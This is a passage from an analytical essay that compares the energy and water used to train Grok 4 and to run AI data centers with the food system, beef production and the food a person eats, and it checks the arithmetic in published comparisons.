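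| Shops | electricity | 38%, with kitchens | 8% | 13% |
| Homes and restaurants | electricity, gas, wood | with shops | 24% | 32% |

The two American columns differ because only one counts the heat that power plants waste. Electricity supplies 96 percent of the energy used in shops and 66 percent in homes and restaurants, but only 9 percent on farms, so counting this heat raises the share of shops and kitchens and lowers that of farms. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the American food supply chain used 4,900 petajoules (1,360 terawatt-hours) of delivered energy and 7,500 petajoules (2,080 terawatt-hours) of primary energy.

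Food is wasted at every stage, and the energy totals already include this waste. FAO's *Energy* (2025) estimates that about a third of all food is lost or wasted, along with 38 percent of the energy the food system uses.

### Where the 30 percent comes from

The FAO published Sims's paper in November 2011. According to World Grain, a trade magazine, the paper put the food sector's energy use at about 95 exajoules (26,400 terawatt-hours), or approximately 30 percent of global energy consumption. The FAO and other UN bodies have repeated the 30 percent figure since.

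The 2021 report by IRENA and FAO cites the 2011 paper for its estimate that food accounts for around 30 percent of global energy use, and the FAO's 2025 page cites the 2021 report. *Interlinkages Between Energy and Zero Hunger* (2026), from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), also gives "around 30 percent", as does the FAO's page for the 2026 International Day of Clean Energy. None of these appears to involve a new calculation. Many of the studies behind the 2011 estimate date from between 1995 and 2008, so the share reflects conditions about twenty years ago.

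The 2011 paper warned that the FAO's data were sometimes unreliable, incomplete or out of date, and that readers should treat the results as "indicative only". The 2025 page has no such warning.

Some of the paper's other numbers justify the warning. It puts processing and packaging at 50 to 100 megajoules per kilogram of food sold. If 7 billion people each ate one kilogram a day, that would take at least 128 exajoules a year, more than the 95 exajoules for the entire food system. The range may be right for heavily processed food, but it can't be an average. Its freight table lists 10 to 20 megajoules for moving a tonne one kilometer by sea. The New Zealand apples took 4.2 megajoules per kilogram over a voyage of roughly 20,000 kilometers, or about 0.2 megajoules per tonne-kilometer, which is roughly 50 to 100 times less.

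The 95 exajoules could still be right despite these mistakes, because Sims and the FAO staff probably didn't calculate it from those two figures. But the mistakes suggest that nobody checked the paper's numbers against one another very closely.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the share refers to. Sims describes food as using 30 percent of the world's primary energy in one place and 32 percent of its final energy in another. These can't both be right, because in 2008 the world used roughly 500 exajoules of primary energy and a little over 300 of final energy (leaving out the oil and gas that became plastics and other materials). Food's 95 exajoules is 19 percent of the primary total and about 30 percent of the final one, so the famous figure is a share of final energy.

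Applying the 30 percent share to primary energy gives a total that is much too high. The world consumed 177,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy in 2024, and 30 percent of that would be 53,000 terawatt-hours, twice the FAO's own estimate. Later wording makes this mistake easier. The 2025 page describes the share as a percentage of "globally available energy", which is not a category in energy statistics, and an earlier FAO brief used a similar phrase.

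Even as a share of final energy, 30 percent is hard to reconcile with the national figures Sims quotes: nearly 16 percent for the United States, about 20 percent for Britain, and 30 percent for New Zealand, which exports much of its food. He also attributes more than half of the food system's energy to the 50 or so richest countries. If food takes 30 percent of the world's energy but about 20 percent in those countries, they must use around 240 of the world's roughly 320 exajoules. Food would then take nearly 60 percent of the energy used everywhere else, including China and India. The highest share Sims reports is 55 percent, for some African countries where people cook mostly with wood.

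The numbers are much more consistent if total world energy use is 500 exajoules. Food would then take about 18 percent of the energy in the poorer countries and 19 percent overall. This isn't conclusive, because the national studies may not all have measured the same kind of energy. But 19 percent is a more believable interpretation of the FAO's total than 30 percent.

Figures labeled "food system" may also cover only farms. IRENA and FAO have a chart of energy consumption in agri-food systems by region, but its axis label mentions only agriculture and the scale stops at 4.5 exajoules, so it evidently shows energy used on farms. Their statement that Africa accounts for only about 4 percent of the energy used in agri-food systems seems to come from the same farm data, since a full count would include the large amount of energy African households use for cooking.

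### The estimate of 13 percent

*Energy use in the global food system* (Usubiaga-Liaño, Behrens and Daioglou, 2020) estimates the energy use of the whole food system for each year from 2000 to 2015. They found that food's share of the world's net energy use fell from more than 15 percent in the early 2000s to about 13 percent by 2015.

They used input-output analysis, a method that economists developed to trace how industries depend on one another. It starts from a large table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a bakery spends 30 cents on flour for every euro of bread it sells, and the mill spends 50 cents on grain for every euro of flour. A euro of bread then requires 30 cents of flour and 15 cents of grain. The grain requires fertilizer and diesel, the fertilizer requires gas, and so on in ever smaller amounts. The researchers multiply the output needed from each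 industry by the energy that industry uses per euro, and add up the results:

> food energy = energy per euro of output × output that food purchases require, added up over all industries, + energy used in home kitchens

The study's table, a database called EXIOBASE, covers 200 product groups in 44 countries that make up more than 90 percent of the world economy, and it combines the remaining countries into five regions. To estimate the energy used in home kitchens, the study multiplied each country's household energy use by a model's estimate of the share that goes to cooking and refrigeration.

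The study counts food and drink that people buy in shops, restaurants and hotels, and everything needed to produce them, including fertilizer, packaging, transport and services. It leaves out meals in places such as schools, hospitals, prisons and stadiums. Cooking and refrigeration are the only household uses it includes, so it doesn't count hot water for washing up or the drive to the supermarket.

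"Net energy use" is the energy that people and companies end up using plus all the energy lost along the way, such as waste heat from power plants. The researchers chose this measure to avoid counting the same energy twice, once as coal and again as the electricity made from it. Worldwide, net energy use is close to primary energy.

On that basis, the world used roughly 570 exajoules in 2015, and the food system's 13 percent share was about 74 exajoules, or 21,000 terawatt-hours. The growth reported in the study leads to a similar figure. The world used around 420 exajoules in 2000, and the food system's 15.5 percent share was about 65 exajoules. Food system energy use then grew by about 14 percent by 2015, to about 74 exajoules.

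The method traces energy use back through the whole supply chain in the same way for every country. By contrast, separate studies of farms, factories and kitchens may overlap or leave gaps when added together, because someone has to decide where each one stops. But the method assigns the same amount of energy to every euro of an industry's output, whether the industry sold instant noodles or fresh pasta, so its results are more reliable for the whole food system than for particular foods. For example, Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues point out that their "grains" group includes biscuits, pastries and stuffed pasta, which contain meat, oil and sugar.

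The results for the poorest countries are also less reliable, because EXIOBASE groups most of them together and because so much of their energy use is in the home. Households use 89 percent of the food system's energy in Africa and 55 percent in the poorer parts of Asia, compared with 13 to 16 percent in North America, Europe and the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. Wood fires waste so much heat that Africa's food energy use per person is closer to Europe's than one would expect.

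### Why the two estimates differ

Most of the gap between 30 and 13 percent comes from using different denominators. The FAO divides 95 exajoules by about 320, while the 2020 study divides about 74 by 570. Dividing the FAO's total by primary energy gives 19 percent, within the 15 to 20 percent range that Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues quote from earlier work.

That still leaves a difference of 21 exajoules between the totals, and the real gap may be larger. If the FAO's 95 exajoules is final energy, it leaves out the losses in power plants, and including them would raise it above 100. The different data years don't explain the gap either, because the FAO's data are older and food used less energy then, so the FAO's total should be lower.

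Cooking with wood probably explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Both include it, but hardly anyone measures it, because rural families gather much of their own fuel. People burn roughly 25 exajoules of wood, charcoal and dung a year in simple stoves and open fires, equal to a third of the 2020 study's total for food. Those fires also heat homes, so researchers have to judge how much of the fuel to count as cooking, and reasonable estimates could easily differ by several exajoules.

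Studies also differ in what they count. Sims's sources for rich countries include dishwashing, hot water and shopping trips. These choices can change the result a great deal even where the data are good, as in the United States. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that food accounted for only 7 or 8 percent of US energy use in 2016, about half the 16 percent that Sims quotes from an earlier study. They leave out the energy used to produce imported food, packaging materials, farm equipment and kitchen appliances. They also leave out the raw materials for fertilizer, which probably excludes much of the gas that goes into ammonia. This may be why farm chemicals account for only 2 percent of their total.

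The 2020 study's estimate of 74 exajoules is the better figure for the whole food system because it comes from one method applied to one year and its definition of energy is clear. The FAO's 95 exajoules is useful as a high estimate. No global estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced either.

### Farms, fertilizer and fossil fuels

Estimates that cover fewer stages and leave out cooking are more reliable. Sims estimates that farms directly use 6 exajoules, and other estimates are about 6 and 7, so his figure is unlikely to be wrong by more than about a quarter. Adding his 9 exajoules for making fertilizer and machinery brings farming to 15 exajoules, or 4,200 terawatt-hours. This total is less certain, because another estimate that Sims mentions put direct and indirect energy use together at just over 9 exajoules in 2003.

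These farm figures also include crops that nobody eats, such as cotton and maize grown for fuel, so the energy used to grow food is somewhat lower. Sims leaves out forestry, but energy statistics don't separate the fuel a tractor uses in a cotton field from the fuel it uses in a wheat field.

*Power Shift* (2023), a report for the Global Alliance for the Future of Food, a group of philanthropic foundations, quotes an industry estimate that fertilizer accounts for 1.2 percent of the world's energy use. That share of 2024 primary energy would be about 2,100 terawatt-hours, close to Sims's 1,900 for 2000. The report divides 1.2 percent by the FAO's figure of 30 percent for food's share of the world's energy, and concludes that fertilizer takes about 4 percent of the food system's energy. If food takes only 13 percent of the world's energy, fertilizer's share is about 9 percent.

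The claim that food systems account for at least 15 percent of all fossil fuel use comes from the same report. Dalberg Advisors, the consultancy that did the research, had no global data and extrapolated from a few places. Its sources gave 13.6 percent for the United States, 14 percent for Brazil and 13 to 14 percent for the European Union, along with a narrower EU estimate of about 5 percent. For India, it used agriculture's share of diesel use, 13 percent, as a stand-in for all fossil fuels.

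None of these figures reaches 15 percent, so "at least 15" isn't an average of them. Dalberg seems to reason that the true share must be higher because the figures omit some things, including the manufacture of fertilizer, pesticides and machinery. That is plausible for the countries on the list, but the list has no African country, and its figure for India covers only diesel.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 study. Fifteen percent of the fossil fuels burned in 2015 would be about 70 exajoules, while Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues found that the food system used 74 exajoules from all energy sources, including wood. They found that fossil fuels supply 65 to 87 percent of the food system's energy in rich regions and less in most poorer ones, though the share is 95 percent in the Middle East. About 10 percent of the world's fossil fuels would fit their results better.

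### Energy in and food out

Another measure, the energy return on energy investment, divides the energy in food by the energy people used to produce it. A value above 1 means that the food contains more energy than people put in. *Energy input and food output* (Rasul, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024) calculates this ratio for 20 regions by linking EXIOBASE to a second model, which follows 123 farm products through trade and processing.

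Worldwide, food production returned 0.68 units of food energy for each unit of other energy it used in 1995, and 0.91 in 2019. The return was above 1 in East and West Africa and in South and Southeast Asia, where farming is less industrialized. It was highest in West Africa, at 2.70. Animal products accounted for almost 60 percent of the energy used but provided 18 percent of the calories.

Better farming may explain little of the improvement. Rasul suggests in Technology Networks' *Animal Products Use More Energy Than They Deliver* that rich regions may have moved to higher-calorie diets, or may import more food from places where it takes less energy to grow.

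The figure of 1.1 units of energy input per unit of food energy probably doesn't include cooking. Kaye, MacDonald and colleagues estimate in *Energetic closure of the spatially resolved global food system* that the world's crops contained 5,980 kilocalories per person per day in 2015, and that the food supply contained about 48 percent as much, or 2,870 kilocalories. For 7.4 billion people, that supply is 32 exajoules a year. Multiplying by 1.1 gives an energy input of about 36 exajoules, about half of the 74 that the 2020 study found with kitchens included.

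Across the whole food chain, each unit of food energy takes 2.3 units of other energy by the 2020 study's total, or 3 by the FAO's. People throw away or don't absorb some of that food energy. Counting only what their bodies use, which Kaye and colleagues put at 2,396 kilocalories a day, raises the 2020 study's ratio to 2.7. The ratio for the United States is much higher. Sims quotes a study from 2000 that found about 7 units of energy for each unit of food energy, from farm to table.

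All of these figures leave out sunlight. West African farmers can get back 2.7 times the energy they and their suppliers put in because their crops also collect energy from the sun. Sims counts only the energy people add to make the land more productive, and excludes sunlight and human and animal labor. Leaving out sunlight is reasonable for a comparison with data centers, since nobody has to generate or pay for the sunlight that falls on a field. The energy stored in the world's harvested crops was about 68 exajoules in 2015, nearly as much as the whole food system used from other sources. Plants store only around one percent of the light that reaches them, so counting all of it would add thousands of exajoules.

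The table lists the global figures from the narrowest boundary to the widest. The first three are based on data from the 2000s, and the current values are probably somewhat higher.

| What it counts | Source | Energy per year | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making nitrogen fertilizer | Sims | 5 EJ (1,400 TWh) | other fertilizers, all farm work |
| Direct energy use on farms | Sims | 6 EJ (1,700 TWh) | making fertilizer and machinery, fishing |
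| Farms plus making fertilizer and machinery | Sims | 15 EJ (4,200 TWh) | fishing, everything after the farm gate |
| The whole chain in 2015, from fertilizer to kitchen | Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues | about 74 EJ (21,000 TWh) | meals in schools and hospitals, shopping trips |
| The whole chain, FAO's 2011 total | World Grain | 95 EJ (26,400 TWh) | probably the losses in power plants |

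## Comparing a training run with food production

Training Grok 4 took as much energy as the world's food system uses in about six minutes, counting only the electricity the data center drew. Counting the gas burned to generate that electricity raises the figure to 19 to 26 minutes. Adding xAI's experiments, and leaving shops and kitchens out of the food total, raises it to between 80 minutes and two hours.

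### Working out the ratio

A fair comparison uses the same kind of energy on both sides, the same period, and boundaries that match. It also needs a range, because nobody knows either side precisely. The arithmetic itself is short:

> minutes of food-system use = energy of the run ÷ yearly energy of the food system × 525,600

Epoch AI's figure of 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 petajoules, measures delivered electricity. The FAO's total for food, 95 exajoules a year, is probably delivered energy too. The training run therefore used about 1/85,000 of the energy used for food in a year, or about six minutes' worth.

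The 74 exajoules that Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues found includes the heat that power plants waste, so the comparable figure for training Grok 4 is the energy in the gas burned to generate its electricity. Our World in Data puts the typical efficiency of plants that make electricity from heat at 38 to 41 percent. At 41 percent, the run would have used 2.7 petajoules of gas. xAI's mobile turbines were probably less efficient. In EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*, American simple-cycle turbines needed 10,999 Btu per kilowatt-hour in 2024, even at full load. At that rate, an efficiency of 31 percent, the run would have used 3.6 petajoules.

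Deciding which stages to count on each side takes more judgment. The whole-chain totals for food include cooking at home, which resembles using a finished model more than training one. They also include food that people throw away, so the AI total should include failed runs and abandoned experiments. The closest figure for food production alone is Rasul and colleagues' estimate that farming, fertilizer and food processing used 44.4 exajoules a year in 2015 to 2019. It includes power-plant losses but excludes shops, restaurants and kitchens, and it replaces the rougher figure of 36 exajoules calculated from their ratio of energy input to food output. Grok 4 and its experiments together used perhaps 600 to 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which took 7 to 10.4 petajoules of gas to generate.

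| Grok 4 | Food | One part in | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, electricity (1.1 PJ) | whole chain, as delivered (95 EJ) | 85,000 | 6 minutes |
| Final run, gas at 41% efficiency (2.7 PJ) | whole chain, with power-plant losses (74 EJ) | 27,000 | 19 minutes |
| Final run, gas at 31% efficiency (3.6 PJ) | whole chain, with power-plant losses (74 EJ) | 21,000 | 26 minutes |
| Final run and experiments, gas at 31% (7 to 10.4 PJ) | whole chain, with power-plant losses (74 EJ) | 7,100 to 10,600 | 49 to 74 minutes |
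| Final run and experiments, gas at 31% (7 to 10.4 PJ) | farming, fertilizer and processing (44.4 EJ) | 4,300 to 6,400 | 82 to 124 minutes |
| Final run, electricity (1.1 PJ) | energy used directly on farms (6 EJ) | 5,400 | 98 minutes |

The last row pairs electricity with delivered energy because farms mostly burn diesel, which loses little on its way to the tank.

Uncertainty about xAI's computing widens the range of these results. The final run probably used at least about 235 gigawatt-hours, which is less than five minutes of the FAO's total. Colossus could have used at most about 1,200 gigawatt-hours in the year before Grok 4 came out. Generating that much electricity from gas would take as much energy as farming, fertilizer and processing use in two and three-quarter hours.

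The food totals are also uncertain, though this matters less here. Rasul and colleagues doubled their 44.4 exajoules to allow for the missing stages and got 89 exajoules, or about 15 percent of the world's energy use. That falls between the other two totals, but it isn't an independent check because they took the share of the missing stages from the FAO. The age of the data also makes little difference. The world used 592 exajoules in 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Renewables soar, but fossil fuels continue to rise*, and 13 percent of that is 77 exajoules, 4 percent more than the 2015 figure.

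The choice of period makes a bigger difference, because comparing the run with a year of food production spreads its energy over twelve months. If the run lasted 115 days, it drew an average of 112 megawatts, while the food system uses about 3 million megawatts continuously. During that time, the run used one part in 27,000 of the food system's power, three times the share in the yearly comparison. The run took place in the United States, and its electricity equals two hours of the delivered energy that the American food supply chain used in 2016. Its gas equals about four hours of that chain's primary energy.

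### All of AI against all of food

Food is an industry and Grok 4 is a single product, so a comparison of food with AI as a whole is also useful. The same conversions work for the energy that AI data centers, or all data centers, use in a year.

| | AI data centers | All data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2025 | 155 TWh (0.56 EJ) | 485 TWh (1.75 EJ) |
| Share of the food system's 95 EJ, both as delivered | 0.6% | 1.8% |
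| Fuel needed at 41% efficiency | 1.4 EJ | 4.3 EJ |
| Share of the food system's 74 EJ, both with losses | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Electricity as a share of direct energy use on farms (6 EJ) | 9% | 29% |

The fuel figures are too high for data centers that run on wind, solar or hydropower, which lose nothing as waste heat. Ostrovsky estimates that roughly 65 percent of data centers' energy is nonrenewable in 2026. Dividing that part by the 41 percent efficiency and leaving the rest unadjusted gives 1.1 exajoules for AI, or 1.5 percent of the food system's energy use.

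The gap is smaller when only electricity is counted. Usubiaga-Liaño and colleagues found that at most 21 percent of the food system's energy comes from electricity, or about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year. AI data centers use at least 3.6 percent as much electricity as the food system, and all data centers use at least 11 percent as much. These shares are more relevant to planning power stations and transmission lines, because diesel burned in tractors puts no load on the grid.

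The comparison is still uneven because the food total includes home refrigerators and stoves, while the data center total leaves out the phones and laptops people use to read a chatbot's answers.

### The town of 4,000 people

The best-known comparison for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's, which equates the electricity used in the training run with the energy of every kind, including gasoline, that a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Its figure of 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person is sound in itself, since EIA's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* (2024) gives 279 million Btu for 2023, or about 82,000 kilowatt-hours.

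The comparison became more misleading as it was repeated. *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, reported that the run needed about 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, equal to the annual consumption of a town of 4,000 people. The article doesn't indicate that the town's consumption includes its cars. If the figure were all electricity, it would come to 77,500 kilowatt-hours per person, more than seven times what a whole American household uses in a year.

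It takes only one more slip to turn 4,000 people into 4,000 homes, when the run's electricity would supply about 29,000. That number holds whether one uses the 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year per household in EIA's *Energy use in homes* or the 10,791 per residential customer in EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*

If we count fuel for both the training run and the town, the run equals the energy use of about 12,000 people if xAI's turbines were 31 percent efficient, or about 9,000 if they were 41 percent efficient. The same run equals the electricity use of 29,000 homes. The number of homes is higher because it counts only household electricity, while the number of people counts all the energy they use, including gasoline and their share of what factories and offices use.

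The size of the town also depends on where it is. Based on EIA's other figures, the same gas would supply a town of about 3,500 people in Alaska, 20,000 in Rhode Island, or 45,000 at the world's average energy use. An American town suits American readers, but a reader in India who sees "a town of 4,000" will greatly underestimate the energy.

### Beef, rice and burgers

Most published comparisons between AI and food are about water, so they are a poor guide to energy. Several also contain mistakes.

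The news site illuminem, summarizing a 2024 Washington Post article, wrote that training GPT-3 used 700,000 liters of water, as much as it takes to produce 100 pounds of beef. The comparison holds if a kilogram of beef takes 15,415 liters, the World Economic Forum's (2021) figure. But that average includes the rain that falls on pasture and feed crops, whereas the 700,000 liters is water that data centers evaporated on site. Our World in Data's chart *Freshwater withdrawals per kilogram of food product* leaves out rain and gives 1,451 liters per kilogram of beef from a beef herd. At that rate, 700,000 liters would produce more than 1,000 pounds.

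The estimate for AI depends just as much on what is counted. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), the source of the 700,000 liters, estimated a total of 5.4 million liters once it included water used off site, such as at power stations. The blogger hauntsaninja noticed in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* that the paper's training figures count the data center's overhead twice, which inflates them by 17 percent. Depending on these choices, training GPT-3 used as much water as producing 86 to 8,200 pounds of beef.

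Verma and Tan's Washington Post article, *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, put the water for training Meta's Llama 3 at 22 million liters and, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Using GPT-4 to generate 100 words consumes up to 3 bottles*, equated it with growing 4,439 pounds of rice. That rice figure is nearly five times too low. The article lists among its sources the study behind Our World in Data's chart, which gives 2,248 liters per kilogram of rice. At that rate, 22 million liters grows 9,786 kilograms, or about 21,600 pounds. Someone evidently divided 9,786 by 2.2046, the number of pounds in a kilogram, instead of multiplying, because the division gives 4,439. The article also seems to have counted rain for beef but not for rice.

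Epoch AI made a more plausible farming comparison. It estimated that training Grok 4 used about 750 million liters of water and compared this with a year's irrigation of a square mile of American farmland. That much water would cover a square mile to a depth of 29 centimeters, a believable amount for a season. Mezha described all of it as cooling water, though about a quarter was used in supplying and burning the gas. The estimate may be too high, because Epoch AI used industry averages, and simple-cycle turbines consume no water when they run.

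*From Tokens to Burgers* (Bontigui and Patel, 2026) compares the water use of xAI's newer data center, Colossus 2, with that of the American burger chain In-N-Out. It estimates that the site uses 346 million gallons a year at its initial size of 400 megawatts. For the burgers, it counts only irrigation and other water from rivers and wells, which comes to 245 gallons for a cheeseburger with two patties. An average restaurant sells the equivalent of 600,000 of these a year, which take 147 million gallons. By these estimates, the data center uses as much water as 2.35 restaurants, which the paper rounds up to 2.5.

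Some of their inputs favor the data center and some don't. They used beef from the dry American Southwest, where cattle feed needs far more irrigation than elsewhere, and this raises the water figure for the burgers. But the data center's total includes 66 million gallons that it flushes through its coolers and discharges, which they say doesn't count as consumption. Leaving that water out lowers the ratio to 1.9. They also give 8.9 million tokens of chatbot output per gallon, but their own totals work out to 11 million.

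Reading the burger count as a measure of overall resource use creates a bigger problem. Bontigui and Patel's assumptions imply that Colossus 2 uses 2.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At 80 to 100 megajoules per kilogram of feedlot beef, and a quarter pound of beef per burger, a restaurant's yearly beef takes about 1.7 gigawatt-hours to produce. The data center therefore uses as much energy as it takes to produce the beef for some 1,500 to 1,900 restaurants, rather than two and a half. In-N-Out has just over 400. Including buns, cheese and cooking would lower the estimate, but it would still be far above two and a half.

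The same happens with GPT-3, whose 1,287 megawatt-hours of training electricity equals the energy used to produce 46 to 58 tonnes of beef, or more than 100,000 pounds rather than 100. Training Grok 4 took as much electricity as producing 11,000 to 14,000 tonnes takes energy, or about three times that counting the gas burned to generate the electricity.

The water and energy comparisons give different results because livestock use a lot of water for each unit of energy, and because data center operators can use more of one to save the other. Evaporating water is an efficient way to remove heat, and Bontigui and Patel note that cooling without it takes more power. In *AI Datacenters Drink More Water Than You Think*, the blogger bedwards objects to the burger comparison partly because choices that change a site's water use also change its carbon emissions. An operator can therefore lower a data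 center's water use, as measured in burgers, by burning more gas.

### What a small share proves

Bontigui and Patel conclude from their calculation that people who want to slow down data centers because of water are "looking at the wrong problem". Andy Masley, a writer known for disputing claims about AI's resource use, makes a similar argument. He says in a Sentient Media article that a building full of pigs uses about 1,000 times as much water as a building full of computers. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that data centers consumed about 0.2 percent of America's fresh water in 2023. In Bateman and Masley (2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, he argues more broadly that data centers aren't especially resource-intensive.

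This reasoning works for setting priorities, since food offers far more scope for cutting the world's energy use. The FAO estimates that 38 percent of the energy used to supply food goes into food that is lost or wasted. That is about 28 exajoules a year, or 20 times the fuel that all AI data centers needed in 2025. A government with money for one efficiency program should probably spend it on cold storage or better stoves rather than on training runs.

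A small user of energy may still need scrutiny, because nearly everything is small beside food. The electricity used to train Grok 4 equals a year of diesel for about 6,000 of the world's 27 million tractors, at an average of 185 gigajoules each. Even 6,000 tractors don't matter to the world's energy use, but all the tractors together account for most of the energy that farms use directly. If each tractor were exempt from scrutiny because it uses so little, all of them would be exempt.

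World and national shares also don't show where the effects fall. Data centers may use 0.2 percent of America's fresh water, but Verma and Tan report that Google's used nearly a quarter of the supply in The Dalles, a town in Oregon. Ostrovsky cites a University of Tennessee analysis which found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates respiratory diseases, rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus after the gas turbines arrived. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in a year, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data center construction. That estimate is disputed. Some analysts blame poor forecasting by the grid operator, and a 2025 study found that retail prices often rose less in states with many data centers.

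Growth further weakens the argument that AI's energy use is too small to matter. The food system's energy use rose about 14 percent between 2000 and 2015, while data center power needs have been roughly doubling every year, by Ostrovsky's account. If that continues, American AI data centers could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. At 75 percent load, they would use about 660 terawatt-hours a year, nearly half the delivered energy that the whole American food supply chain used in 2016. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest single training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A 100-day run at 75 percent of that would use as much energy as the world's food system uses in two and a half to ten hours, instead of six minutes. The growth could slow, and sustaining it would require a great many new power stations, but anyone deciding now whether to build them has to consider that AI's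 share may no longer be small in 2030.

People need food, but they don't need all the energy used to produce it. This weakens the argument that AI's energy use is a waste, however small, because food is a necessity and chatbots aren't. Livestock products take most of the energy used in farming and food processing but supply less than a fifth of the calories, so the need to eat justifies the energy used for rice and beans much better than the energy used for extra meat. Bontigui and Patel anticipate the argument and reply that critics should put an economic value on what a data center produces. That is a fair demand, though Bontigui and Patel don't do it either.

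Comparing totals is misleading in AI's favor because everyone eats, while ChatGPT, the most used chatbot, had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a billion people shared all the fuel used to generate AI's electricity in 2025, each would account for about 380 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 2,800 for the average person's food. AI's energy use per person would then be 14 percent of food's, rather than the 1.8 percent found by comparing totals. The 14 percent is an upper limit, since other chatbots also have users and much AI work serves businesses.

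To decide whether to use a bit more or a bit less, one needs to know the energy use and benefit of one more unit, which these ratios don't measure. A short message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, and a kilogram of feedlot beef takes 22 to 28 kilowatt-hours, the same energy as 37,000 to 46,000 messages. Someone trying to shrink their footprint would do more by skipping one steak dinner than by giving up chatbots for a year. AI agents can take around 50 watt-hours per request. At that rate, about 500 requests match the kilogram of beef, and a heavy user could make that many in a few weeks.

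Training is different because xAI used the energy for Grok 4 before customers had access to the model, so they cannot reduce it by using the model less. The developer decides whether to train the next model and how large to make it, and energy prices have little effect on that decision. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed, the electricity to train Grok 4 cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 percent of an estimated $490 million for the whole run. Even if the price of electricity doubled, a developer willing to spend that much on a run would probably go ahead.

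## Comparing AI training with feeding and raising a person

Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of energy. That is as much as there is in the food that about 16,000 people eat in their first 20 years, or as much as about 190 Americans use in 20 years for everything, including cars, heating and a share of the country's factories. The number of people is more than eighty times larger if we count only their food.

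This kind of comparison became well known in February 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used it to defend AI's electricity use.

### What Altman and Amodei said

On 20 February, while in New Delhi for an international AI summit, Altman gave a live interview to The Indian Express, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Anant Goenka, who runs the newspaper group, asked him about claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times.

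"It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman replied. He said it takes "20 years of life and all of the food you eat" before a person gets smart. He added that this followed the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who "learned not to get eaten by predators" and worked out science.

Altman also called it unfair that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses for one "inference query", as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*. He wanted to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses to answer it. By that measure, he said, AI has "probably" caught up already. But he accepted that concern about AI's total electricity use was "fair" and called for a fast move to nuclear, wind and solar power, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman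 gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related analogy about data rather than energy the same month, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Models read trillions of tokens in pre-training, more than anyone sees in a lifetime. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day would reach about 220 million by the age of 20, and one trillion is more than 4,500 times that.

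Amodei explains that a model starts from random weights, while a person is born with a brain that evolution has already organized. He therefore places pre-training "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution", though he says he doesn't know the full answer.

If he is right, it makes some sense to compare a training run with more than one childhood. But Patel put another interpretation to him, based on the views of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that a system that really learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing. If so, the huge amount of training would show only that the method is inefficient.

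### The energy of a childhood

Altman gave no numbers, but the calculation is easy:

> number of people = energy of the run ÷ (energy per person per year × 20)

The simplest comparison counts the energy in the food. Kaye and colleagues calculated that people's bodies use a worldwide average of 2,396 kilocalories a day across all ages, with national averages from 2,025 in Timor-Leste to 2,845 in the Bahamas. Children need less than adults, so 2,300 is a reasonable figure for the first 20 years, though perhaps a little high. That is 2.7 kilowatt-hours a day, or 19.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Dividing 310,000 megawatt-hours by 19.5 gives about 16,000 people.

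A body burns food roughly as a turbine burns gas, so it is better to compare food with the gas burned to train Grok 4 than with the electricity used. At efficiencies of 41 and 31 percent, training took about 760 to 1,000 gigawatt-hours of gas, equal to the energy in the food of 39,000 to 51,000 people.

A better count uses the energy needed to supply the food rather than the calories in it, because most people who worry about energy use have fuel and electricity in mind. Armstrong and colleagues' total for the American food supply chain in 2016, divided by 323 million people, comes to 4.2 megawatt-hours of delivered energy per person per year, or 6.4 of primary energy. Over 20 years, the primary energy adds up to 129 megawatt-hours, which is 6.6 times the energy in the food itself and close to the farm-to-table ratio of 7 that Sims quotes for the United States.

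The broadest comparison counts all the energy an American uses, about 81,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1,620 megawatt-hours over 20 years. By this measure, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity equals the energy 190 people use in 20 years. Like Epoch AI's comparison with a town of 4,000, this leaves out the gas burned to generate the electricity. Including it raises the number to between 470 and 620 people.

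| Counted for each person over 20 years | Energy per person | People equal to the run's electricity | People equal to the run's gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food eaten | 19.5 MWh | 16,000 | 39,000 to 51,000 |
| Supplying that food, US | 84 MWh delivered, 129 MWh primary | 3,700 | 5,900 to 7,800 |
| All energy use, US | 1,620 MWh primary | 190 | 470 to 620 |

The gas column is the more consistent one. Adding xAI's experiments would make every number in the table two or three times as large.

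The middle row is the closest to what Altman described, because he talked about food and the row counts energy that someone had to produce. Its result depends on the country. The world's food system uses about 2.8 megawatt-hours per person per year, less than half the American figure, so at the world average the run's gas would feed 14,000 to 18,000 people for 20 years. Armstrong and colleagues leave out imported food and packaging, so the American row probably overstates somewhat the number of people the gas would feed.

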